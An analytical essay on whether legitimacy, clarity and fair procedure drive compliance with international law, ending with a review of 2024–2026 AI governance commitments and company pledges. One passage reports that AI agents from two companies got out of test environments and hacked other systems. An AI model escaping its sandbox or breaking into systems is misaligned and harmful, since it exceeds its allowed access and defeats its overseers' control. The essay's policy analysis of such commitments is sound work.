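A refusal that requires real sacrifice is better evidence of commitment than a statement that requires little. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, a recent working paper by Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, covers 188 UN resolutions on violations of international law from 1946 to 2023 and treats a vote for such a resolution as a sign of compliance. Voting this way requires much less sacrifice than such a refusal, and a government can condemn someone else's invasion while breaking plenty of rules itself. The data also seem to contain errors. A table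 of examples names Turkey as the violator in a 1947 resolution on threats to Greece, but the resolution concerned support for Greek guerrillas from Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. The paper doesn't test whether legitimacy affects compliance, so it adds little here.

### Whether clearer rules are better kept

Determinacy looks like the easiest of Franck's four properties to test, because researchers can read a rule and judge how clear it is. Few have done so directly. Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2011), in *Policy Matters But How?*, found that EU member states broke complex directives more often than simple ones. But a complex rule can still be clear, as the later definition of the continental shelf shows. Complex directives also take more staff and money to carry out, so the managerial model explains this result at least as well as determinacy does.

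They also found fewer violations of directives that built on existing EU law. Franck expected established rules to have a stronger pull toward compliance, so this fits his theory too. The simpler explanation is that a government has less to change when a directive only updates an old law.

Counting violations can also make clear rules look worse than they are. The Commission can easily prove a breach if a directive sets an exact limit for a pollutant, but if the directive requires "reasonable efforts", a government can do very little and still have a defence. The vague directive may have fewer recorded violations even though governments do less to follow it. This might be one reason Thomson and his colleagues found violations where directives left little discretion.

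In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow rated how well each side in the twentieth century's wars between states had followed the laws of war on matters such as chemical weapons, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. Compliance was best on chemical weapons and worst on civilians. This fits Franck's theory, because it is easier to agree on whether an army has used poison gas than on whether a bombed factory was a military target.

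But governments can comply with a ban on gas more easily than a ban on attacking civilians, even if they care equally about both. A frightened or angry soldier can shoot a civilian without orders, whereas a gas attack usually needs supplies and a decision from senior commanders.

Morrow's main finding is that each side tended to behave as well or as badly as its enemy, and this reciprocity was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. A clear treaty may help partly because both sides can recognise a violation and respond to it, which is closer to the enforcement model than to Franck's account. Morrow also found that democracies behaved better if they had ratified the treaty, while ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved. This may partly reflect a sense of legal obligation, although it could also be a selection effect.

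Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel measured legal clarity more directly in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (2011) by judging how strong each side's legal claim was in territorial disputes since 1945. Governments were more likely to seek a peaceful settlement when the law clearly favoured one side than when it gave neither side an advantage.

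This is good evidence that clear law can change what governments do, but not that they obey because they think they should. Huth and his colleagues argue that clear law gives both sides obvious terms on which to settle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road benefit from a rule about who goes first, even if neither respects the people who wrote it. Settling a dispute is also different from keeping a rule, since a government can refuse to compromise and wait without breaking any law.

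### What happens when an organisation loses legitimacy

If legitimacy makes states cooperate, an organisation that loses it should become weaker. Thomas Sommerer, Hans Agné, Fariborz Zelli and Bart Bes tested this in *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022). They used media reports to track public criticism of 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020, and identified a crisis when the criticism became unusually intense. They then looked at how each organisation's resources, institutions and ability to make decisions changed.

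They found no general decline. Some crises weakened an organisation and others were followed by improvements, depending on who criticised the organisation and how it was set up. They argue that a crisis also makes supporters pay attention and gives members a reason to fix what is wrong. In one of their two detailed cases, the UN climate negotiations drew fierce criticism after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding treaty, but produced the Paris Agreement six years later.

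The study is evidence against the view that criticism ruins an organisation. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because an organisation can keep its budget and pass decisions that its members ignore. Public criticism is also an imperfect sign of lost legitimacy. People may protest against an organisation because they think it has authority, and ignore one they consider worthless.

To test whether legitimacy affects compliance, researchers would have to track how well members followed an organisation's rules as their confidence in it fell. The EU's record allows a rough version of this test. Enthusiasm for European integration has waned since the early 1990s, but the rate of recorded violations fell by more than four fifths between 1994 and 2012. Börzel attributes the improvement mainly to changes in the laws. More of them amended existing legislation, and more were technical measures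 that the Commission adopted without a parliamentary debate, so they required fewer changes from governments and drew less attention from voters.

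## What negotiations and surveys of officials show about fair procedures

The EU's records show which governments broke which rules, but not how the same governments would have behaved if the rules had come from a fairer procedure. Researchers can't test this by assigning governments to organisations at random, but they can describe imaginary organisations with randomly varied features and ask experienced officials how well the members would follow the rules.

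### What officials expect from an imaginary organisation

Tokhi and colleagues ran an experiment like this between May and November 2021. They emailed about 12,000 permanent staff at 35 organisations, including the World Bank, the WTO, NATO and the African Union. About 8.4 percent responded, and 978 people completed the experiment.

Each official read a short description of an organisation that had enough staff and money to do its job. The descriptions varied in four other features, each with two versions, and every official saw one of the 16 combinations. The officials said whether they expected the member states to fully comply, comply, barely comply or not comply. Tokhi and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from -2 to 2 and counted "don't know" as 0. The table shows how much the average answer rose when the description used the second version of a feature.

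| Feature | First version | Second version | Rise in expected compliance | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A few powerful members dominate | All members can take part | 0.145 | 0.13 |
| Penalties | Public shaming | Economic sanctions | 0.170 | 0.16 |
| Monitoring | States' own reports | Several sources, including inspections | 0.076 | 0.07 |
| Expertise | In-house staff | Staff and outside experts | 0.060 | 0.06 |

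These effects are small. A rise of 0.13 standard deviations would move an official from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile of optimism. All four features together explain less than 1 percent of the variation in the answers, so officials disagreed mostly for other reasons.

Only the results for decisions and penalties are statistically significant. Tokhi and colleagues conclude that these two features matter more than inspections and outside expertise, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.12 to 0.14, so the true effect of inspections could easily be as large as the effect of letting everyone take part.

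The fairness result also depends somewhat on how one treats the 61 people who answered "don't know". Scoring them as 0 assumes that their view lies halfway between "barely comply" and "comply", which is a strange way to read that answer. When Tokhi and colleagues dropped these answers and used a four-point scale, the effect of fairness fell from 0.145 to 0.083. Most of that drop comes from the shorter scale, on which "barely comply" and "comply" are one point apart instead of two. In standard deviations, the effect is still about 0.13, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level unless the analysis controls for the officials' age, sex and education. The effect of sanctions remains significant with or without these controls.

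The response rate in Tokhi and colleagues' survey is low but seems to be normal for such officials. According to *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2025), about 8 percent of World Bank staff answered a survey that offered no reward, and the chance to win an Amazon voucher lowered this to about 5 percent. Because Tokhi and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, low participation shouldn't bias the comparison among those who answered, but the many who didn't answer might have reacted differently.

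### Why expectations are not compliance

The experiment by Tokhi and colleagues measured only what officials expect states to do, so it can't show that legitimacy leads states to comply, although they write that it does. Because these officials see in their work how governments respond to rules, their expectations are better evidence than those of students or the general public. But the officials may also be repeating a belief that is common in their profession, since international organisations often present equal participation as one of their strengths.

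Even if the officials are right, it may not be for the reason Franck gives. Members that take part in decisions can soften the rules before adopting them, as Britain did with the EU directive on environmental assessments. The description did not say how demanding the rules were, so an official could expect better compliance because the rules would be weaker, without thinking that anyone would feel more obliged to obey them.

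Testing how the features work together would be more revealing. Inspections, for example, might matter only if the violations they find lead to economic sanctions, as the worked game suggested. *Why Do States Comply With International Institutions*, a conference summary of the project by Tokhi, Binder and Tuncer-Ebetürk, also mentions the idea that legitimacy matters most where monitoring and enforcement are weak. That is the most important case for voluntary compliance, and the experiment could in principle address it by comparing the effect of fairness with and without sanctions. But the January 2024 draft, which still lacked a conclusion, reports only the separate effect of each feature. With about 61 officials for each combination, only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

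### Scoring the fairness of real negotiations

Real negotiations show what governments did, although researchers can't control how fair the talks were. In *Procedures matter*, Albin and Druckman (2014) studied 62 negotiations, of which 22 were on trade, 20 on arms control and 20 on the environment.

They divided procedural fairness into four principles. Fair representation means everyone the agreement will affect has a place in the talks. Fair treatment means the parties get a hearing and the chair applies the rules consistently. The third principle is transparency, and the fourth is voluntary agreement, which means nobody forces a party to accept.

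For the environmental cases, two coders who did not know the hypotheses read histories of each negotiation. They scored each principle that came up on a scale from 0 to 3, in half-point steps. A 3 meant the principle had a very important positive influence on the talks, and a 0 meant it had a very important negative one. The coders agreed on roughly 80 percent of their judgments, discussed the rest, and left a few for Albin and Druckman to settle.

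The coders also scored how effective each negotiation was. They considered how many issues the parties resolved, how long this took, how many parties supported the result and how comprehensive it was. They judged whether the result created gains for everyone or mainly divided a fixed benefit.

| Subject | Talks with two or a few parties | Large multilateral talks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Very strong link (12 cases) | Very strong link (10 cases) |
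| Arms control | Strong link, mostly from half the cases (10 cases) | No clear link (10 cases) |
| Environment | No clear link, or a negative one (10 cases) | Correlation of 0.82 (10 cases) |

In trade negotiations, fair procedures were much more strongly linked to good agreements than fair division was, and fair division helped only where the procedures were fair too. But *Justice and Negotiation*, a review by Druckman and Wagner (2016), reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the two kinds of fairness in the trade cases, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributed.

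The other two subjects, arms control and the environment, give nearly opposite results. *Bargaining over Weapons* reports that fair procedures correlated with effective results in bilateral arms talks but not in multilateral ones, where distributive fairness correlated with more substantial agreements. In the environmental cases, procedural fairness correlated with effective results only in the large conferences. In the small environmental talks, the correlation became negative (-0.67) once Albin and Druckman held distributive fairness constant.

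They suggest that bilateral environmental talks often involve a polluting country and a weaker one that suffers from the pollution. Treating the two as equals may then clash with their real bargaining power. The same reasoning might explain why fairness helped in the bilateral arms talks, if many of them were between powers as evenly matched as the United States and the Soviet Union. But with only ten negotiations in each group, it is easy to think of an explanation for any pattern. Even the high correlation of 0.82 has a margin of error from about 0.4 to 0.95, and a single unusual negotiation could change it a good deal.

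Among the principles, fair representation had the strongest link with effectiveness in the large environmental conferences, at 0.79. Transparency seemed to matter less. If that is right, governments care more about taking part in the negotiations than about whether outsiders can observe them. Fair representation is also difficult in practice, because a conference with 190 delegations can hardly let all of them draft every paragraph.

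Joanna Depledge, who has studied the climate talks, warned in 2005 that too much concern for equal procedures can prevent agreement. Powerful countries may lose interest if they can't shape the deal, and small ones can use the rules to delay it. Negotiators sometimes avoid this by letting a small group work in private and then asking everyone to approve the text. This sacrifices some transparency and representation, but every party can still reject the text.

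### Whether fairness produced the good agreements

Fair talks and good agreements could also be correlated because talks that are going well are easier to run fairly. A chair who expects a deal has time to hear everyone, but when talks are collapsing on the last night, the chair may let a few governments negotiate without the others.

Druckman and Wagner list several precautions against reverse causation. Researchers can define fairness and effectiveness separately, score them from different documents, and change the order in which coders score them. These steps make it less likely that a coder who admires an agreement will also score the talks as fair, but they don't help if success made the talks fairer.

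The documents may also be biased. In the environmental study, most of them were books and articles by people who knew how the negotiation had ended. Historians of a failed conference look for what went wrong, and excluded delegations readily tell them, but accounts of a successful conference may omit the same complaints.

Some of the definitions also overlap. If many governments support an agreement, coders are likely to say that those governments accepted it voluntarily, and broad support also counts towards the effectiveness score. Part of the correlation may therefore come from counting nearly the same thing in both scores.

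A third problem is that some subjects are easier to agree on than others. One of the fairest and most effective negotiations in the environmental sample produced the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency prepared a draft, and the chairs of three working groups made sure that many countries took part. The negotiators finished within weeks. But the Chernobyl reactor had exploded that April, and many governments were angry at how late the Soviet Union had told them. They all wanted to know about the next accident, and promising to report their own required little of them.

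Druckman and Wagner contrast cases like this with the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where the organisers violated several principles and the talks did not produce a durable agreement. A small group of leaders wrote the final text, and the full conference only "took note" of it. Yet the conference was trying to decide who should pay for changing the world's energy supply, which would have been hard under any procedure. That difficulty may be why the leaders resorted to a small group.

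Following one subject over time deals with part of this problem. In a 2015 book on climate, trade and biosafety talks, Kai Monheim did this by tracing how the organisers' decisions to open up or close off the process affected whether the parties moved towards agreement. For instance, the WTO failed to launch a new round of trade talks in Seattle in 1999 but succeeded in Doha two years later with a more inclusive process. This comparison is better because the subject was much the same. But the Doha meeting also took place two months after the 11 September attacks, when many governments badly wanted to show they could cooperate.

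Fair procedures probably help large negotiations. Monheim's cases and the scores for trade and the environment all support this, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the correlations suggest.

### Whether fair talks lead to agreements that last

All three of Albin and Druckman's studies measure how good the agreement looked when the negotiations ended, not whether the parties complied with it. For example, the coders found that all four procedural principles played an important role in the 1987 talks on the Montreal Protocol, but Russia still missed its deadlines.

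A negotiation can also score badly and still produce a treaty that states mostly comply with. The talks on the law of the sea scored among the lowest in the environmental sample for both fairness and effectiveness. But the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention now has about 170 parties, and the United States, which never joined, accepts most of its rules as customary law. An index that penalises slow talks will give a lower score to a nine-year negotiation like this one, even if the time was well spent.

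The best evidence on later compliance comes from disputes between individuals. Druckman and Wagner cite field research in which Dean Pruitt and his colleagues checked whether people had kept their mediated agreements months later. Long-term compliance depended more on whether people thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they had achieved their goals or liked the agreement. The quality of the agreement did not predict whether it would last.

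This supports the theory that fair procedures produce compliance, at least among individuals, but it casts doubt on research that uses the quality of an agreement as a proxy for compliance. If a good agreement between two neighbours is no more likely to last than a mediocre one, the same may be true of agreements between governments.

Studies of agreements between governments are less encouraging. *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes* (Wagner and Druckman, 2010) analysed negotiators' statements in eleven historical negotiations. Fair procedures were associated with agreements that benefited both sides, mainly when the procedures led negotiators to share information and look for solutions together. In a later review, Druckman and Wagner report that neither fair procedures nor joint problem-solving was related to how long the agreements stayed in force. Agreements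 that gave more attention to fair division lasted longer.

Equal treatment in the final terms of peace agreements also seems to matter. Albin and Druckman found in 2012 that fair procedures were associated with more durable peace when equality was central to the agreement. This is plausible, because a rebel army that gets a fair hearing but no share of power has little reason to stay disarmed. But the number of years an agreement lasts is an imperfect measure of compliance, since a treaty can stay in force for decades while its members ignore it.

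Druckman and Wagner illustrate the role of procedures with two civil wars. In Mozambique, the Catholic community Sant'Egidio brought the government and the rebels together for patient, direct talks, and the 1992 agreement ended a war of about 15 years. In Sierra Leone, the two sides communicated mostly through intermediaries, public statements and fighting, and their 1996 agreement soon collapsed. But Mozambique also got several thousand UN peacekeepers and foreign money to turn the rebel movement into a political party, while Sierra Leone had no comparable help at the time.

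Fair procedures can also hide an unfair result. Druckman and Wagner use the term "false justice" for talks in which weaker parties can speak but have no influence. They mention peace talks in which rebels got a hearing but the agreement favoured the government. The 1989 Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste may be a milder example. Any UN member could take part, and delegates adopted the text by consensus, but industrial countries dominated the talks and many countries lacked seats on the subcommittees. A government that later realises its participation was only for show may feel less bound than if nobody had consulted it.

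### How experienced policymakers treat low offers and doubtful promises

Policymakers might be more hard-headed than the citizens and students in most experiments. Brad LeVeck and several colleagues tested this in 2014 with 102 policy and business leaders, who averaged 21 years of relevant experience. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

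Students and members of the public often refuse offers as low as 10 dollars out of 100, although refusing leaves them with nothing and someone who cared only about money would accept. LeVeck and his colleagues found that the experienced policymakers they studied were even more likely to refuse such offers, and that those with more experience tended to demand more.

This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because refusing costs the player money. It suggests that governments may reject an agreement they consider lopsided even when it would leave them better off. But the policymakers might have refused out of professional habit. A negotiator who becomes known for accepting 10 percent will keep getting offers of 10 percent, so routinely refusing is sensible in real bargaining, even if it makes no sense in a single game. The experiment also tested only whether people accept a given division,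 so it doesn't show how the procedure used to reach a deal affects them or whether they would keep a deal they had accepted.

In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor looked more closely at the link between joining an agreement and complying with it. They recruited 95 Americans with long experience of trade policy, including former members of Congress, senior officials and business executives. Each read about a proposed trade agreement. In one version, an independent body would promptly punish violators by taking away some of their benefits, and the other had no formal punishment. The participants said how likely they were to sign, then answered again after being told that their own country had a 50 percent chance of failing to comply.

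The average likelihood of signing fell by about 15 percentage points. If participants had mainly feared formal punishment, the drop should have been much larger when the agreement included it. The difference was only about 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

These policymakers disliked making promises their country might break, even when no institution would punish it. Partly because the more patient participants reacted more strongly, Hafner-Burton and colleagues think the policymakers were probably worried about reputation or informal retaliation. But a sense of obligation would produce a similar drop. The researchers had also reminded everyone that breaking the agreement could damage their country's credibility, which may have made reputation seem more important. Every participant received the bad news, so there was no comparison group to show how much the answers would have changed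 simply from asking twice.

Participants were less willing to sign agreements they doubted their country could keep, which is direct evidence of how the selection effect could arise. The experiment did not vary fairness, so it can't show whether participants would take a promise more seriously if they thought the agreement was fair.

It also bears on the worry that penalties discourage states from joining. The possibility of punishment made little difference even to people who had just learned that their own country might be punished. Together with the views of the officials in the experiment by Tokhi and colleagues, this suggests that a penalty might improve compliance without driving many members away. But fewer than 50 people read each version, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Participants who imagine signing a treaty also don't have to defend it to an angry industry.

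Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor also ran two survey experiments with 243 professional activists from around the world, who had 12 years of advocacy experience on average. They chose activists because they can see where international law helps them press governments to comply, which is one way a treaty can influence a government. But the experiments were about how law helps activists' work, and an activist can make good use of a treaty without caring whether it was drafted fairly. Researchers could learn more about fairness by telling some activists that a few powerful states had dictated a treaty, then asking all of them whether they would build a campaign on it.

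## How clear, inclusive and well kept today's AI commitments are

The policymakers in these experiments judged hypothetical agreements. By December 2026, governments and companies had made several real commitments on AI, which differed greatly in who joined them and what they required.

| Commitment | Who took part | What it asks for | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 57 states and the EU negotiated it | AI use that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Nothing yet, because it is not in force |
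| EU AI Act and code of practice (2024–25) | EU lawmakers; independent experts drafted the code with over 1,000 participants | Documentation of general-purpose models, and safety measures for the most capable | Fines and limits on market access |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | No set penalty |
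| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Shared evaluation methods, some outside testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts | No set penalty |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | All UN members could take part | Scientific assessment and discussion | There is no duty to breach |

### A treaty that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. According to alainberset.ch, the secretary general's website, all the members negotiated it along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico. Companies, campaigners and academics contributed as observers.

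The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member countries. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including 15 member countries. Only the EU had ratified it, in May, and that does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. Even if the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

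After that, the parties will report to one another on what they have done, much as under the managerial model. Each party can also decide how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to these companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". The same company may therefore face quite different requirements in Norway and Ukraine.

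### European rules with real penalties

The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Developers that refuse to sign the code still have to obey the Act. Most large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

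Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

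The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If so, the Commission can impose severe penalties, but the rule they would enforce is unclear.

### Promises to the White House

The six companies that signed the American accord on 29 September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said they agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", and said federal legislation might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*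 (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The September text contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord by then.

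None of this carries a penalty, but the companies have reasons to worry about ignoring it. When the task force started work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that hires an auditor because it fears legislation is not complying voluntarily in the sense used here. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, doubts that this pressure is enough and argues in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

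### The Paris Call and the UN

The Paris Call came out of talks that President Macron hosted on 9 November. About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and the heads of major AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early news reports had counted six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and five smaller companies also signed. The United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not.

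In the Paris Call, developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting the models down, even during training. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. The signatories were more cautious about incidents, recognising "the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

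The UN includes almost every country but has asked the least of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a regular dialogue where governments can discuss AI. Neither can require a government to do anything. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and lost 117 to 2. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. No country has yet taken on any obligation as a result.

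### Two clauses on outside checks

The Accord and the Paris Call both cover letting outsiders check a company's models, so their clauses are a good test of Franck's four properties.

Under the Paris Call, developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the deadlines added to the Accord, each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House (quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

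The Accord's clause is more determinate than the Paris Call's. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors. If a company with no auditor claimed to have kept its promise, the claim would be laughable, which is Franck's test. A company that signed the Paris Call could refuse outside testing of a model by saying that testing was not appropriate for it. Unlike the reservation in the Nicaragua case, which named who would decide what was domestic, the Paris Call does not say who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company does.

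But the Accord's clause is clear mostly about hiring an auditor, which is the easy part. As Stan points out, it sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The White House statement also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what the auditor must be allowed to see. A company could comply fully by signing a contract for a narrow review on December 31. The September text called the auditors "independent", while the December statement calls them "external". The change may just be loose drafting, but an external firm that depends on one client is not very independent.

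The two clauses are closer on symbolic validation. President Trump signed the Accord and told reporters it was "almost like a constitution", but the White House then published the deadlines in an informal place, its Rapid Response account on X. Nine leaders signed the Paris Call, and the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) traces its origins to the G7's Hiroshima process, the 2024 Seoul commitments and a Security Council meeting. These origins probably give it a little more standing abroad than the Accord has, but both are too new to have much.

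The Paris Call is arguably coherent in principle. There is a good reason to test a dangerous model more thoroughly than a harmless one, much as there was for the different treatment in the trade preferences Franck defended. But each developer applies the standard to itself, so two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions. The reference to "existing practices" makes this more likely, because a company that has never allowed outside testing could cite that as its existing practice. The Accord's clause treats the six signatories alike but leaves out other developers, including Microsoft.

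Neither clause does well on adherence. The Accord is neither a treaty nor a statute, and the Paris Call is a political declaration, so the rule that treaties are binding applies to neither. But they have some indirect links to law. Signatories of the Paris Call also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which matters wherever such standards exist. In the United States, regulators can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so a false public claim about audits might have legal consequences.

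Procedural fairness also requires impartial application, and the Accord's wording can't fix the problem that the administration oversees companies whose executives have given money to the president's side. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't prove that OpenAI will get favourable treatment, but competitors could reasonably wonder whether it will.

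### Whether including more people makes rules vaguer

One government and six companies set the auditing deadline, the clearer of the two clauses, while the vaguer one came from talks with governments on four continents. Everyone who has to sign a text can ask for another qualification, so a wider process tends to produce a vaguer text. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 fits this pattern. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed it, and it committed them to almost nothing specific.

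Still, two clauses can't establish a rule. The Accord itself was vague when the same six companies signed it in September, and they became more specific because they met officials again two months later. The Paris Call's signatories might do the same.

The EU's code of practice shows that a broad process can produce a fairly exact rule. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must get independent outside evaluations. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers who searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer can still argue about what counts as similar, but it can't simply decide that testing is inappropriate. The drafting took most of a year, and the drafters knew a regulator would eventually use the result. Some campaigners complained that the large developers had privileged access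 to the drafters, so the process was less equal than the number of participants suggests.

A narrow process can also produce a rule that outsiders can't read. In August 2026 the White House agreed with OpenAI, Google, Meta and other large companies on a voluntary framework for government testing of new models, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework may be clear to the companies that have seen it, but other companies can't plan to comply with it, and the public can't judge whether anyone does.

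How inclusive these agreements are also depends on who should have a say. The Accord does well if procedural fairness means giving a say to those who must follow the rule, since all six companies negotiated their own obligations, but badly if it means giving a say to everyone the rule affects. The Paris Call does only somewhat better by the second standard. Sierra Leone was the only African government to sign it, and no Latin American government did.

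### How companies kept their earlier promises

The Accord's first deadline has not yet passed and the Paris Call has no deadlines, so neither has a record of compliance, though two older sets of pledges do.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including testing their models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the promises into a detailed rubric and used it to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

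On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. The companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so low ones don't necessarily show widespread neglect. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and a company with excellent security would score zero if it described none of it publicly. The pledges were also narrower than they sound. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than the best available in 2023. Some signatories, such as Adobe, arguably never built a model that the testing promise covered.

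The second set of pledges dates from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later twenty, each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

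Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the twelve published frameworks they found on 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best part of every existing framework would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would accept or specified what would make them pause development.

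The twelve companies with these low scores did publish a framework, as they had promised. The scores measure how good the frameworks are, so they concern effectiveness rather than compliance. The eight companies without a framework in the study have a worse record on the promise itself. Several of the twelve, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published frameworks before the summit, so they had little left to do to keep the promise.

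Publishing a document is also easier than following it under commercial pressure. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. Companies had committed to transparency but not to a deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides could find support in the text. A rule with a deadline, like the one in the Accord, would have settled the argument.

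Clear terms do not guarantee compliance, though. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its computing power and learned about the shortfall only when members of the team left and talked to reporters.

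### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

In 2023 Anthropic made perhaps the most ambitious promise by any AI company, which was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. The company also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the security measures alone. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk and leaves open a delay if it is ahead of its rivals and thinks a catastrophe is reasonably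 likely.

Critics were not persuaded. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which gained over 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February decision as evidence. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set the company back, so if the company drops the promise for that reason, it was never much of a constraint.

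In Anthropic's defence, the 2024 version of its policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without similar ones, and it announced the change openly. A pause by only one company might also reduce the danger very little, or even increase it if that company was the most careful.

By the definition used here, Anthropic did not break its rule, because it changed the rule first, much as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the penalty applied. A company that writes its own rules can keep a perfect compliance record by changing any rule it would otherwise break.

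The episode fits the enforcement model fairly well. Anthropic had written the rule itself, so it could hardly complain that the procedure was unfair or that it had no say. But it had no assurance that other companies would hold back too. Unlike the Brown students' vote for a fine, Anthropic's promise to itself gave no sign of what Google or OpenAI would do.

### What these records can reveal about states

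There is almost no record of how well governments keep AI commitments, because the AI treaty is not in force and the political declarations require too little to test compliance. Company pledges do not fill this gap, since they do not show how governments would behave under a treaty.

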